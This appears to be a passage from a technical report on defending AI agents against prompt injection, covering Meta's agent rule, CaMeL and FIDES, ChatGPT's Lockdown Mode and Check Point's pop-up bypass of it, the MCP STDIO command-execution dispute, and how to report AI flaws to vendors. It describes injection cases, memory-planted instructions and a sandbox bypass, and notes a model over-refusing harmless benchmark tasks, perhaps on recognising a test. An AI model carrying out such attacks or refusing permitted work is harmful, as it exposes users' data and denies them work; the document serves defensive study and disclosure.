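An agent that needs all of them should have human approval for its actions or some other reliable check. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta by counting any change the agent can make, as well as any route for sending data out. It therefore covers attacks that steal nothing, such as the one that made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter.

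Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user approves the draft. But an attacker might take over a trusted sender's account, an assistant without private data can't manage a real mailbox, and Meta warns that users may approve things without reading them.

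The rule also doesn't show developers how to enforce the limits. Meta's travel assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources, and Meta suggests blocking addresses that the agent has constructed. ChatGPT had a similar block when ZombieAgent bypassed it with a list of ready-made addresses, so the strength of the protection depends largely on how the developer defines a trusted source.

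CaMeL and FIDES apply finer-grained limits than Meta's rule. Under Meta's rule, an agent that reads a stranger's email and has access to private data can't send anything unsupervised for the rest of the session, unless it gives up one of those properties. FIDES could still let it send a message to a recipient the user had chosen, because the labels show that the stranger didn't influence the choice of recipient. Meta's rule takes much less work to apply, though, and a developer can use it before writing any code.

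### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a partial redesign in a widely used product. It changes what ChatGPT is permitted to do but leaves instructions and data mixed together in the model's input. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans, and an update on 4 June extended it to personal accounts. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, describes the effects:

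| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT doesn't retrieve them |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked where they conflict with the mode |
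| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | Unchanged |

The browsing limit is stricter than OpenAI's index of public addresses, which still lets ChatGPT contact an attacker's website. Under the limit, ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages, so its requests never leave OpenAI's network and nothing reaches the attacker's server.

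Injections can still distort ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode, for instance through an uploaded file. Memory could be another weakness, because users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and Radware's ZombieAgent showed that instructions planted in memory can take effect in later conversations. An instruction that did nothing in a locked chat might therefore work in a later unlocked one if it had been saved to memory.

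OpenAI made ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode optional because of the features it removes. The company says the mode is for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams, and that most users don't need it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, and it can't run alongside Developer Mode.

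Willison inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings must not provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI doesn't go that far, but in the same announcement it introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some network features whose risks it says the industry hasn't fully addressed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls the mode "a band-aid, not a fix". That is fair as far as prompt injection itself goes, but for people who turn it on, the mode removes much of ChatGPT's ability to send private data to strangers.

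### The pop-up bypass

On 5 November 2026, Check Point, which sells security products, published a way to bypass Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the weakness was in a feature that displays web pages written in ChatGPT's code blocks. Code in these pages could be malicious, so ChatGPT ran it in a sandbox and asked the user before letting it contact an outside server.

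Pop-up windows were an exception. ChatGPT had replaced the browser's window-opening function with a version that required approval. But it had replaced only one copy, and a page could use another copy that still opened windows without approval. The sandbox's settings allowed pop-ups and exempted them from its restrictions, so a window opened this way could send data anywhere.

Duggan (2026), who runs a small security firm, summarises Check Point's report in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*. In an older desktop version of ChatGPT, a malicious custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT set up by another user) could send the whole conversation to an attacker without the user clicking anything. In other cases, the attacker could display a fake login page or software update. Check Point reported no real attacks.

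OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September by removing the sandbox's permission to open pop-ups. Check Point retested its technique and found that it no longer worked.

The preview feature and Lockdown Mode both arrived in February 2026. Limits on OpenAI's servers probably couldn't have stopped the leak, because the preview runs on the user's device and a pop-up uses the user's own connection.

### Coding errors and failed filters

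Ordinary code failed here, as filters have failed elsewhere. The victim of a leak wouldn't care which was to blame, but a flaw in ordinary code is easier to repair. Lockdown Mode had a clear rule that data shouldn't leave without permission, and the code failed to enforce it in one place, which engineers could find and correct. A filter can't be corrected this way because nobody can write down what all malicious text looks like.

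Removing the permission is also more dependable than retraining a filter, because the browser then won't open the window no matter how the attacker writes the page.

A safeguard written in ordinary code can still be superficial. ChatGPT's original protection replaced one copy of a function but left the permission behind it in place, so a variant of the attack could use another copy. The September fix removed the permission, which fixed the root cause for this route.

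A coding error in a fixed rule is worse than an imperfect filter in one respect, because anyone who knows about the error may be able to exploit it every time, whereas a filter that stops 98% of attacks still stops most of them after an attacker has studied it a little. The people who turned on Lockdown Mode also had the most to lose, and some may have trusted ChatGPT with more because the mode was on.

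Such errors aren't rare. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) described a way for data to leave the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A week before the pop-up report, another firm, Parameter Labs, disclosed a separate flaw in the same preview feature, which let an attacker take over an account after the victim opened a shared chat and clicked once. A rule that data can't leave blocks only the routes the developer has identified, and each new feature may add another.

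So fixed rules do fail in a different way, and the difference favours them, but only if the vendor keeps looking for ways around them. CaMeL's interpreter is also software and could contain similar mistakes, but engineers have only one program to examine, as long as nothing in the product can act without going through it.

### The costs of a redesign

The clearest drawback is that the product does less. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many tasks agents completed on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Better models write better programs, so the loss will probably keep shrinking.

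CaMeL's apparent benefit is also falling. In the security test run by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. They warn against concluding from this test alone that CaMeL has large drawbacks and no benefit, because adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model that researchers have tested on a large scale. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because it recognised a security test, so its low attack success rate may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a real product. The main reason for a redesign is to protect against attacks that no benchmark contains yet.

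Some tasks don't suit these designs. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent can't plan its actions without reading the list, because the list contains the instructions the user wants it to follow. FIDES can let the planning model read the list, but if a stranger could have written any of it, the policy will block consequential actions afterwards. An assistant meant to do whatever customers request by email has the same problem. The developer can restrict it to a short list of permitted actions or have a person approve each one.

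None of these designs stops attacks that corrupt an answer without triggering an action. A malicious email can still falsify a summary, and the user may rely on it to make a decision. Restricting the quarantined model to a fixed format, such as yes or no, helps a little because even a wrong answer can't contain a link to a fake login page. But most people want an email assistant for its summaries, which can't be reduced to yes or no.

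Developers also have to rewrite the connections between the model and its tools. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's result by looking at it, but CaMeL's planning model has to write the code that handles the result before seeing it, so every tool description must specify exactly what the tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to both of their benchmarks. They consider it a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. It will be a bigger job for a product that connects to hundreds of other companies' tools, whose formats may change without warning. FIDES requires labels on the data that each tool returns, and multi-CaMeL requires every agent to accept instructions and data separately.

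Someone then has to write the policies and keep them up to date. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports that strict policies stopped every attack in a simulated office, but warns that writing complete policies for real products is much harder. Policies that are too loose let data out, but tightening them too far interrupts users so often that they approve everything.

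OpenAI advises administrators to let people in Lockdown Mode use an app to make changes only if the administrator is confident that nobody untrusted can see the result. FIDES applies almost the same rule automatically, using labels that record who may read each piece of data. ChatGPT administrators have to judge each app and action themselves, usually without having built the app or being able to see how it handles the data.

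## Deciding who should fix a flaw in a shared component

The apps and tools that people connect to an assistant often rely on the same protocol and libraries. If a flaw originates in one of these shared components, the developers of each product that uses it can patch the symptom in their own product. Changing the component itself might protect all the products or break many of them. The component's maintainers and the developers who build on it can each have good reasons to expect the other to act, so the flaw may stay unfixed in both places.

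This has happened with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP. OX Security, which sells tools for finding software flaws, added detection of this one to its products. Anthropic had already told the firm that the behaviour was "expected".

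### How STDIO starts a local program

MCP connects a client, which is part of the AI-integrated product, to a server, a program that offers tools such as a calendar search. The client can reach a server over the web or through a transport called STDIO (standard input and output). With STDIO, the client starts the server on its own machine and exchanges messages with it through the text channels that the operating system gives every running program.

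Developers usually do this with one of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made libraries. The SDK needs a command, meaning the program to run, and a list of arguments. In simplified form, a developer might write either of these lines:

```
start_server(command = "python", args = ["calendar_server.py"])
start_server(command = form.command, args = form.args)
```

The first line is safe because the developer wrote the command and users can't change it. The second takes the command from a web form, so anyone who can fill in the form can run any program on the product's machine with the product's permissions.

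The client can't check that a program is an MCP server before starting it, because the check consists of exchanging messages with the program. If the command starts something else, the SDK reports an error only after the program has run. Cantina, a company that sells security services, shows in its account of the code that the TypeScript SDK starts the program without a shell, the part of an operating system that interprets typed commands. This makes it harder to hide a second command inside an argument, but it doesn't help when the attacker chooses the program.

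### How untrusted input reached the command

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had in mind a single AI application talking to a program on the same computer. In that setting, whoever edits the application's settings can already run programs on the computer, so STDIO gives them no new power. Other products then let outsiders influence the settings. OX Security describes several ways in:

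- A settings page. LangFlow, an open-source tool that IBM owns, lets users enter a command. It was designed for local use, but OX Security found 915 copies on the public internet, where a visitor could obtain a session token without logging in.
- A permitted program. Flowise accepted only certain programs and removed special characters. One of the permitted programs has an option that runs any other command, so the researchers got past the check in a single step.
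- A hidden option. Letta AI's settings page offered only web connections, but its server still accepted STDIO if a user altered the request.
- A file that the agent can edit. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, kept its MCP settings in such a file. A malicious web page could make the agent add a server, which then started without the user's approval.
- A public directory. The researchers submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP directories, and nine accepted it. A real attacker could have submitted a malicious one.

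Only the Windsurf attack relied on a model following a stranger's instructions. The first three are ordinary web security flaws, which a developer could introduce and repair without thinking about language models.

### OX Security's report and Anthropic's reply

The research began in November 2025. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* traces it to a flaw in one product, GPT Researcher, which let developers set up their own STDIO server. The researchers contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and repeatedly asked it to change MCP itself, but Anthropic declined.

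flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own product for securing agents, quotes a longer reply from Anthropic. In it, the company calls the behaviour an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and adds, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Both versions of the reply reached the public through OX Security. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, published on 1 May, reports that Anthropic had made no separate public statement and didn't answer its questions.

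Nine days after the first contact, Anthropic revised MCP's security guidance to advise caution with STDIO adapters. The researchers said the change "didn't fix anything". A warning is the weakest kind of fix, but this one at least went to developers, who control what reaches the command.

OX Security published its findings on 15 April, after telling Anthropic of its plans and hearing no objection. By then it had made more than 30 reports to the makers of other products. Its announcement lists ten flaws with CVE entries. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had patched theirs, Upsonic had added a warning, and the other six were listed only as "reported". OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* adds entries for Flowise and LangBot, and lists five related flaws that other researchers had reported in separate products during 2025 and 2026. Those five are better evidence of a recurring problem than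 OX Security's own total, because the researchers who found them weren't all looking for the same thing.

The headline figures for exposure are much weaker evidence. The firm found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. flyingpenguin calls these servers vulnerable, while VentureBeat describes them as having STDIO active. A server with STDIO active isn't necessarily vulnerable, because an attacker also needs a way to set the command. The estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is extrapolated from the 7,374, at about 27 servers for each one found.

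The figure of 150 million downloads seems to combine 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a library built on the SDK, which add up to 152 million. Downloads can exceed installations because an automated build may download a library again each time it runs. Installing FastMCP also installs the SDK, so the total counts some copies twice. The best evidence of real danger is that the researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers.

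### Later changes to MCP

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, before OX Security wrote to the company. The Model Context Protocol blog presented the donation as a way to make the protocol's governance vendor-neutral. A request to change the protocol therefore also concerns the project's other maintainers, although most of the coverage treats the decision as Anthropic's.

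The project's documents come closest to a first-hand defence of the design. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already run any code because the client has started it, and that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". Cantina quotes notes from a maintainers' meeting in March 2026 that read "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

The project had already addressed part of the problem. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that any client offering one-click installation of a local server must first show the user the whole command and ask for approval. The proposal dates from July 2025, half a year before OX Security's report, and is now final. It requires changes to clients but not to the protocol. It also covers only one-click installation, so it wouldn't obviously apply to an agent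 that edits a settings file, as in Windsurf.

A large revision of MCP followed in July 2026. Daniel Vaughan's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026) reports that the release candidate changed nothing in practice for STDIO servers. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the revision moves important security duties from the protocol to developers and operators, the opposite of what OX Security had asked for.

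### The case for leaving STDIO alone

VentureBeat sets out the argument that STDIO exists to start programs and would be of little use if it couldn't start whatever program the caller named. On this view, anyone who can write to the settings has, by definition, permission to run programs on that machine. Limiting what STDIO may start would either break it or move the attack into the program it starts. A standard meant for everyone also can't easily contain one group's idea of which programs are acceptable.

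Leaving the check to the product is also more practical, because the product's developers know where a command came from. The SDK receives the command as plain text, which doesn't show whether a developer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a form. Similarly, Python and most other programming languages have a function for starting programs, and when a website passes a visitor's text to that function, people blame the website rather than the language.

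Smimite, who audited the MCP server in a product called CISO Assistant after reading the research, argues that the finding is narrower than its headline suggests, because it concerns only untrusted text reaching the settings that start a local server. A product that hardcodes those settings, or uses only web connections and refuses STDIO, doesn't have this flaw.

### The case for changing the default

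A developer who passes a stranger's text to a command has made a mistake, but if a dozen teams do it, the shared component's design probably makes the mistake easy. Carter Rees, an AI executive, told VentureBeat that "guidance is not an architectural control," objecting to reliance on thousands of developers to interpret a trust boundary in the same way.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose 200 projects let users add MCP servers, and each has a 99% chance of handling the command safely. On average, two will be vulnerable, and there is about an 87% chance that at least one will be. An attacker can target only the vulnerable ones. The real error rate is unknown because nobody has counted the products that handle the command safely.

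The design also makes the danger easy to miss. Developers who call Python's function for starting programs know what it does, but adding an MCP server looks like filling in connection details. In LangChain's widely used MCP adapter, one field determines whether a settings entry describes a web connection or a local program. Letta AI's flaw came from a similar design, in which changing the connection type in a request turned a web connection into a command.

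LangChain and FastMCP, two libraries that sit between the protocol and applications, have also declined to act. LangChain told OX Security that checking input is "the responsibility of the application author", while FastMCP deferred to the protocol, replying that STDIO starts programs "by design, per the MCP specification". Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the developers of each application to discover the danger themselves.

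### What a change upstream would protect

OX Security proposed four changes:

- letting clients start only servers declared in a manifest, a list written in advance;
- blocking high-risk programs by default;
- requiring developers to set a flag, marked as dangerous, before using a command that can vary;
- making directories verify who published each server.

The first three would change the SDKs or the protocol. The firm claims that one such change would "instantly" protect every product built on them, but the routes it found suggest a smaller benefit.

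| Way in | Fix in the product | Likely effect of changing the SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| Settings page | Let users choose only from approved servers | Stops the attack where the developers never meant to accept free commands |
| Permitted program | Fix the arguments as well as the program | None, if the SDK permits the same programs |
| Hidden option | Refuse STDIO requests on the server | Probably the largest, if STDIO stays off until a developer turns it on |
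| File the agent can edit | Require approval that shows the full command | Small, because a code editor has to start local programs |
| Public directory | Run local servers in a sandbox | None; the directory has to check what it lists |

Flowise checked only the name of the program, and the option that defeated its check would defeat a similar list in the SDK too. flyingpenguin treats the failure as proof that developers can't protect themselves even when they try, but it is also evidence against putting such a list in the SDK. A stricter list would have to exclude the programs that developers normally use to start MCP servers. Cantina recommends a better fix, in which the user picks a server from a catalogue and the product looks up the whole command itself. This is a root-cause fix for that product, because no text from the user becomes part of a command.

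A manifest would serve much the same purpose upstream if an attacker couldn't edit it. Windsurf's agent could write to the settings file, so a manifest stored in a similar file would have the same weakness. Cursor fixed an earlier flaw of this kind by requiring approval before its agent could write to such files.

The dangerous-mode flag has a different problem. The SDK can't detect whether a command is fixed or variable, so it would have to either rely on developers to set the flag for variable commands or require it for every command. In OX Security's own example, the flag accompanies a fixed, harmless command. If every program had to include the flag, developers would soon copy it without thinking.

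A change to the SDKs would also take time to reach users. MCP has ten official SDKs in different programming languages, and a fix reaches a product's users only when that product upgrades. Under the project's security policy, maintainers should check whether a flaw affects other SDKs and release the fixes together, which helps reduce delays between SDKs but doesn't make products upgrade sooner.

### Three earlier defaults

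The maintainers of Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs, faced the same choice. Log4j interpreted special expressions inside the messages it recorded, and one kind could make it fetch code from an attacker's server and run it. When this became public in December 2021, the maintainers first turned the feature off by default. Some configurations were still exposed, so a few days later they removed it from messages. Fixing this in Log4j itself was clearly right, because no developer would expect recording a line of text to run it, and very few needed the feature. But every product that contained Log4j still had to ship its own update, and vulnerable copies stayed in use for years.

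PyYAML, a Python library that reads settings files, had a `load` function that could run code hidden in a file. A safe alternative existed, but `load` had the more obvious name. The maintainers made `load` safe by default in 2018 but soon withdrew that release. In 2019 they added a warning and a supposedly safer default, which researchers then bypassed twice. Since 2021 the function has raised an error unless the developer specifies which kind of loading they want. This broke older programs, but a one-word change usually fixed them. Most settings files contain only plain data, so most developers lost nothing by choosing the safe kind.

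Python has left developers to handle the security risk in its pickle format. A pickle file rebuilds saved objects by running instructions, and Python's documentation has long warned people to open only files they trust. The default hasn't changed, because pickle couldn't do its job without running instructions. Developers kept using it for files from strangers, including downloaded AI models. In January 2025 the machine-learning library PyTorch, which stores models in this format, changed its loading function to accept only numerical data and a short list of other types unless the developer asks for more.

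STDIO is most like pickle because its dangerous behaviour is also its purpose. This supports Anthropic's position, but it doesn't mean that a warning is enough. PyTorch's maintainers could set a safe default that Python's couldn't, because they knew what their users needed from the format. A library for building hosted websites could likewise leave MCP's STDIO off until a developer turns it on. Developers who work on their own laptops would lose nothing, and flaws like Letta AI's would become much less likely.

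### Questions for assigning responsibility

Blame for a flaw and responsibility for preventing the next one can fall to different people, so it helps to ask about them separately.

- Would a competent developer expect the component to treat input this way? With Log4j the answer was no, and the fault lay upstream. MCP's SDKs ask for a "command", so most of the blame for passing in a stranger's text belongs to the product.
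- Who can distinguish safe input from unsafe input? Usually it is whoever knows where the input came from, which for STDIO means the product's developers.
- Who needs the dangerous behaviour? If only some products do, the library closest to the others can turn it off for them.
- How many teams have made the same mistake independently? A high number is a good reason to change the component even when its maintainers aren't to blame.
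- Would the upstream change remove the condition, or only move it to another file or setting?
- What would the change break, and could developers repair the damage easily? PyYAML's final change passed this test, but a ban on the usual programs for starting MCP servers would fail it.
- Who can protect users this week? A product that accepts commands from strangers has to close that route now, whatever the maintainers upstream decide.

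## Reporting a flaw to an AI vendor

After working out who can fix a flaw, a researcher still has to persuade them to do it. The people who triage reports often know nothing about the flaw beyond what is in the report, and they may have dozens of other reports to read that day.

### Finding the channel and reading its terms

Many websites have a security.txt file, which gives the address for security reports in a standard format. Otherwise the vendor may have a page on a bug bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, or a contact address on its own site. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many researchers who look for flaws in AI didn't know how to report one to OpenAI or Anthropic. If a vendor has no channel, a researcher can report the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which accepts reports about any company's software and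 helps to coordinate them.

It's worth checking that the channel is still open. In May 2026 Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Apple introduced a quota on reports while struggling with many false ones written by AI. According to TechSpot, the quota at first blocked a seven-person team from reporting five flaws.

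The next step is to read the legal terms, preferably before any testing. Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Anthropic offers it to people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, though Anthropic alone decides who has done so. Researchers can't demand payment as a condition of disclosure. They may attack only their own accounts, must do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, and can't keep any data they collect. Someone testing a data leak should therefore use two accounts of their own, filled with invented data.

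A vendor's safe harbour doesn't bind other companies. If an attack sends data out through another company's messaging app, the safe harbour doesn't cover what the test does to that app. OpenAI's rules require anyone testing MCP connections to also follow the terms of the third parties involved.

Some vendors' terms limit what researchers can say after they report a flaw. Anthropic's public programme asks researchers to get its written permission before publishing anything. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which researchers must apply to join, requires a non-disclosure agreement. Google asks only for reasonable notice before publication. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write "We buy bugs, not silence" in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

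### What the main vendors accept

The largest vendors distinguish security flaws from bad model behaviour differently. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harms that don't count as conventional security flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* confirms that the company moved AI flaws into a separate programme in 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the programme's scope. Anthropic's current policy dates from May 2026.

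| Vendor | A stranger's text makes the product harm a user | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The policy covers flaws in code and infrastructure, and doesn't mention prompt injection | Out of scope; a separate email address takes them |
| OpenAI | In scope if the attack hijacks an agent at least 50% of the time | Out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns |
| Google | In scope if, for example, it changes the victim's data or leaks it | Out of scope; users can report them inside the product |

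Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $100 and $30,000. Its safe harbour and disclosure terms are in separate documents. Microsoft also publishes a table of severity ratings for AI flaws, so researchers can estimate a flaw's rating before reporting it.

A vendor may say in its policy what it already plans to fix. Anthropic says it is working on a "more holistic fix" for flaws that let Claude Code run commands without the user's permission. It says it will probably close new reports as duplicates if this work covers them. Someone who finds such a flaw should explain why the wider fix might miss it.

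### Describing the failure

SecurityWeek reports that Google's programme excludes prompt injection but includes attacks that modify a victim's account or data. "A stranger's calendar invitation can delete the user's events" is therefore a better title for a report than "Prompt injection in Gemini". Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of this kind of harm in its main products, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that bonuses can raise the total to $30,000. A specific title also makes the vendor less likely to mistake the report for a duplicate, which was Thacker's complaint.

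The report then has to show harm across a trust boundary. Brown and Jaycox explain that Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they usually affect only the session of the person who typed them. A demonstration in which one person plays both attacker and victim on a single account looks much like a jailbreak. The researcher should use separate accounts and state what the attacker could do before and after the attack.

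Success rates matter more in reports about AI flaws than in reports about ordinary software. Brown and Jaycox write that when Google's staff can't reproduce an AI flaw, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts. Even a clear video may not help. Closely related models can respond differently, and a flaw may disappear and come back as the vendor adjusts the model. The report should therefore give the number of attempts and successes, the model and its version, the app, and the dates. Longpre and colleagues found that developers also want the user's location, which can affect what laws apply, but that most forms ask only for the model's name.

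A few attempts can't establish that an attack meets a threshold like OpenAI's 50%. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed at least six times in about 38% of ten-attempt tests. It would succeed at least 17 times in only about one in 800 twenty-attempt tests. The threshold also excludes some attacks that matter. An email that works 10% of the time matters because an attacker can try more than once.

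Variants of a flaw belong in the same report if they have the same cause. Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report unless the researcher needs to chain several to show the harm, and it pays one bounty for all the flaws that come from one underlying issue. Listing the variants together therefore doesn't reduce the researcher's bounty, and it makes it harder for the vendor to close the report after blocking only one wording.

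Proposing a fix can bring a flaw into scope. OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The proposal should name the link in the causal chain that the vendor could remove, because an engineer can't act on "make the model more robust". Even a correct diagnosis may earn little. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, when a report leads only to a warning in the documentation.

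Finally, the two sides need to agree on when the vendor will reply, when the researcher can retest, and when they will discuss publication. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix.

### A weak report and a strong one

Larkpost is an invented email assistant that can add reminders to its user's calendar. A researcher discovers that an email can make it add one that says "Water the plants". A weak report might read:

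> **CRITICAL prompt injection in Larkpost AI!!** I sent an email and your AI obeyed it and changed my calendar. Hackers could take over whole companies with this. Video attached. Please confirm my reward within 48 hours.

The flaw is real, but the vendor could easily decline this report. It doesn't say whether an outsider could change someone else's calendar, how often the attack works or which version of Larkpost was involved. The only harm it demonstrates is an unwanted reminder, and the claim about taking over companies has no support. A strong report on the same flaw is longer, but it gives an engineer enough to act on:

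| Part | What the researcher writes |
|---|---|
| Title | An outside email can add a calendar reminder without the user's approval |
| Product | Larkpost web app, version 4.2, standard model, tested from the UK on 3 and 4 March |
| Failure | The user asks for a summary of new mail. Larkpost reads an outsider's email and adds a reminder that the user didn't request. |
| Boundary crossed | The sender has no access to the calendar but can change it. Both test accounts belong to the researcher. |
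| Results | 17 successes in 20 attempts. With the instruction removed from the email, 0 in 20. |
| Variants | Reworded email: 14 in 20. Shared document instead of an email: 12 in 20. Mobile app, which asks for approval: no reminder added without approval in 20 attempts. |
| Harm | Demonstrated: an unwanted reminder. Not tested: the same function can invite guests, which might send them private details. |
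| Likely cause | The web app runs calendar changes without asking the user. |
| Suggested fix | Use the mobile app's approval box on the web, with the full text of the change in it. Blocking this email's wording would not stop the variants. |
| Dates | Reported 5 March. The researcher can retest within two days of a fix and suggests a call on 2 April to discuss publication. |
| Attachments | The test emails, exact steps and times of each attempt |

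The most useful part of the report is the comparison with the mobile app. It suggests that the missing approval box is what the vendor should fix, and it shows that the vendor's own engineers have already built the repair. The attempts without the instruction show that Larkpost doesn't add such reminders on its own. The researcher also separates what they tested from what they only suspect, which gives the vendor a reason to look into guest invitations without the researcher having to send anyone's private details as proof.

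### How 264 vendors write their policies

Researchers who do all this may still find nowhere to send the result. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025, published by USENIX Security in 2026), Piao, Li and Woods measured how common this is. They took lists of AI products in nine categories from the research firm Gartner and merged the entries by company, which gave them 264 vendors. For each vendor, they looked for a disclosure policy in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's own site.

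One study found no reporting channel for 96 AI vendors, or 36% of those it examined. Another 21 gave only a contact address. About 16% had a policy for receiving reports but didn't pay for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Companies that make models were much more likely than the rest to have a channel. Only 8% of them had none, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms.

The researchers sorted the text of the 168 policies into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the whole sample, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided these policies' text about AI into 422 passages and coded each by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

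The policies named 140 AI flaws as in or out of scope. The most common types were:

| Flaw named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
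| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small. The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection comes from 14 mentions, so two more refusals would have lowered it to 63%. The paper's percentages for harmful output and hallucination also vary slightly from place to place, so the counts are a better guide.

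When a vendor's policy described a flaw by the security rule it broke, such as reading another customer's data, the flaw was in scope 29 times out of 32. This supports the advice to name the specific failure, though it shows only how vendors word their policies. Nobody has tested whether the same report does better under a different title.

Among vendors that explained why they exclude AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said such flaws can't be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch them. A careful report can answer the objections about impact and reproducibility. It can do much less about the claim that a flaw can't be patched, which resembles the argument that gave the paper its title. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability,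 which requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often part of how a feature works and needs protections around it. Thacker and Miessler would dispute whether a given flaw belongs in the second group.

Of the 33 bug bounty programs that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for conventional flaws. Nine paid more than they did for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one.

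Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete. Of these, 67% (32 of 48) offered safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% committed to a response time, compared with 31%. The commitments ranged from fixed periods, such as 90 days, to "as soon as possible". The difference is probably because companies with experienced security teams are more likely both to mention AI and to write complete policies.

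Piao and colleagues group the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46) say how they handle AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage reports and explain their rules in detail. Another 29 simply add AI to an existing policy, and eight send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- Silent vendors (115) have a channel but don't mention AI. For 49 of them, the platform that hosts the policy lets researchers select an AI category anyway.
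- Restrictive vendors (103) are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports.

The profiles include 46 proactive vendors and seven that refuse AI reports, for a total of 53 with a stated position, but the earlier count was 48. The difference is too small to affect the main findings.

The study measures vendors' written policies, not how they handle reports. It classes Cursor as silent, for example, though Cursor has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Conversely, a vendor with an excellent policy might ignore the reports it receives. The researchers also couldn't see private programmes or internal testing.

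Vendors' policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The first was Tripadvisor's decision to exclude its AI product. They listed OpenAI among the eight vendors with a separate, unpaid reporting channel, but OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty now covers prompt injection against agents.

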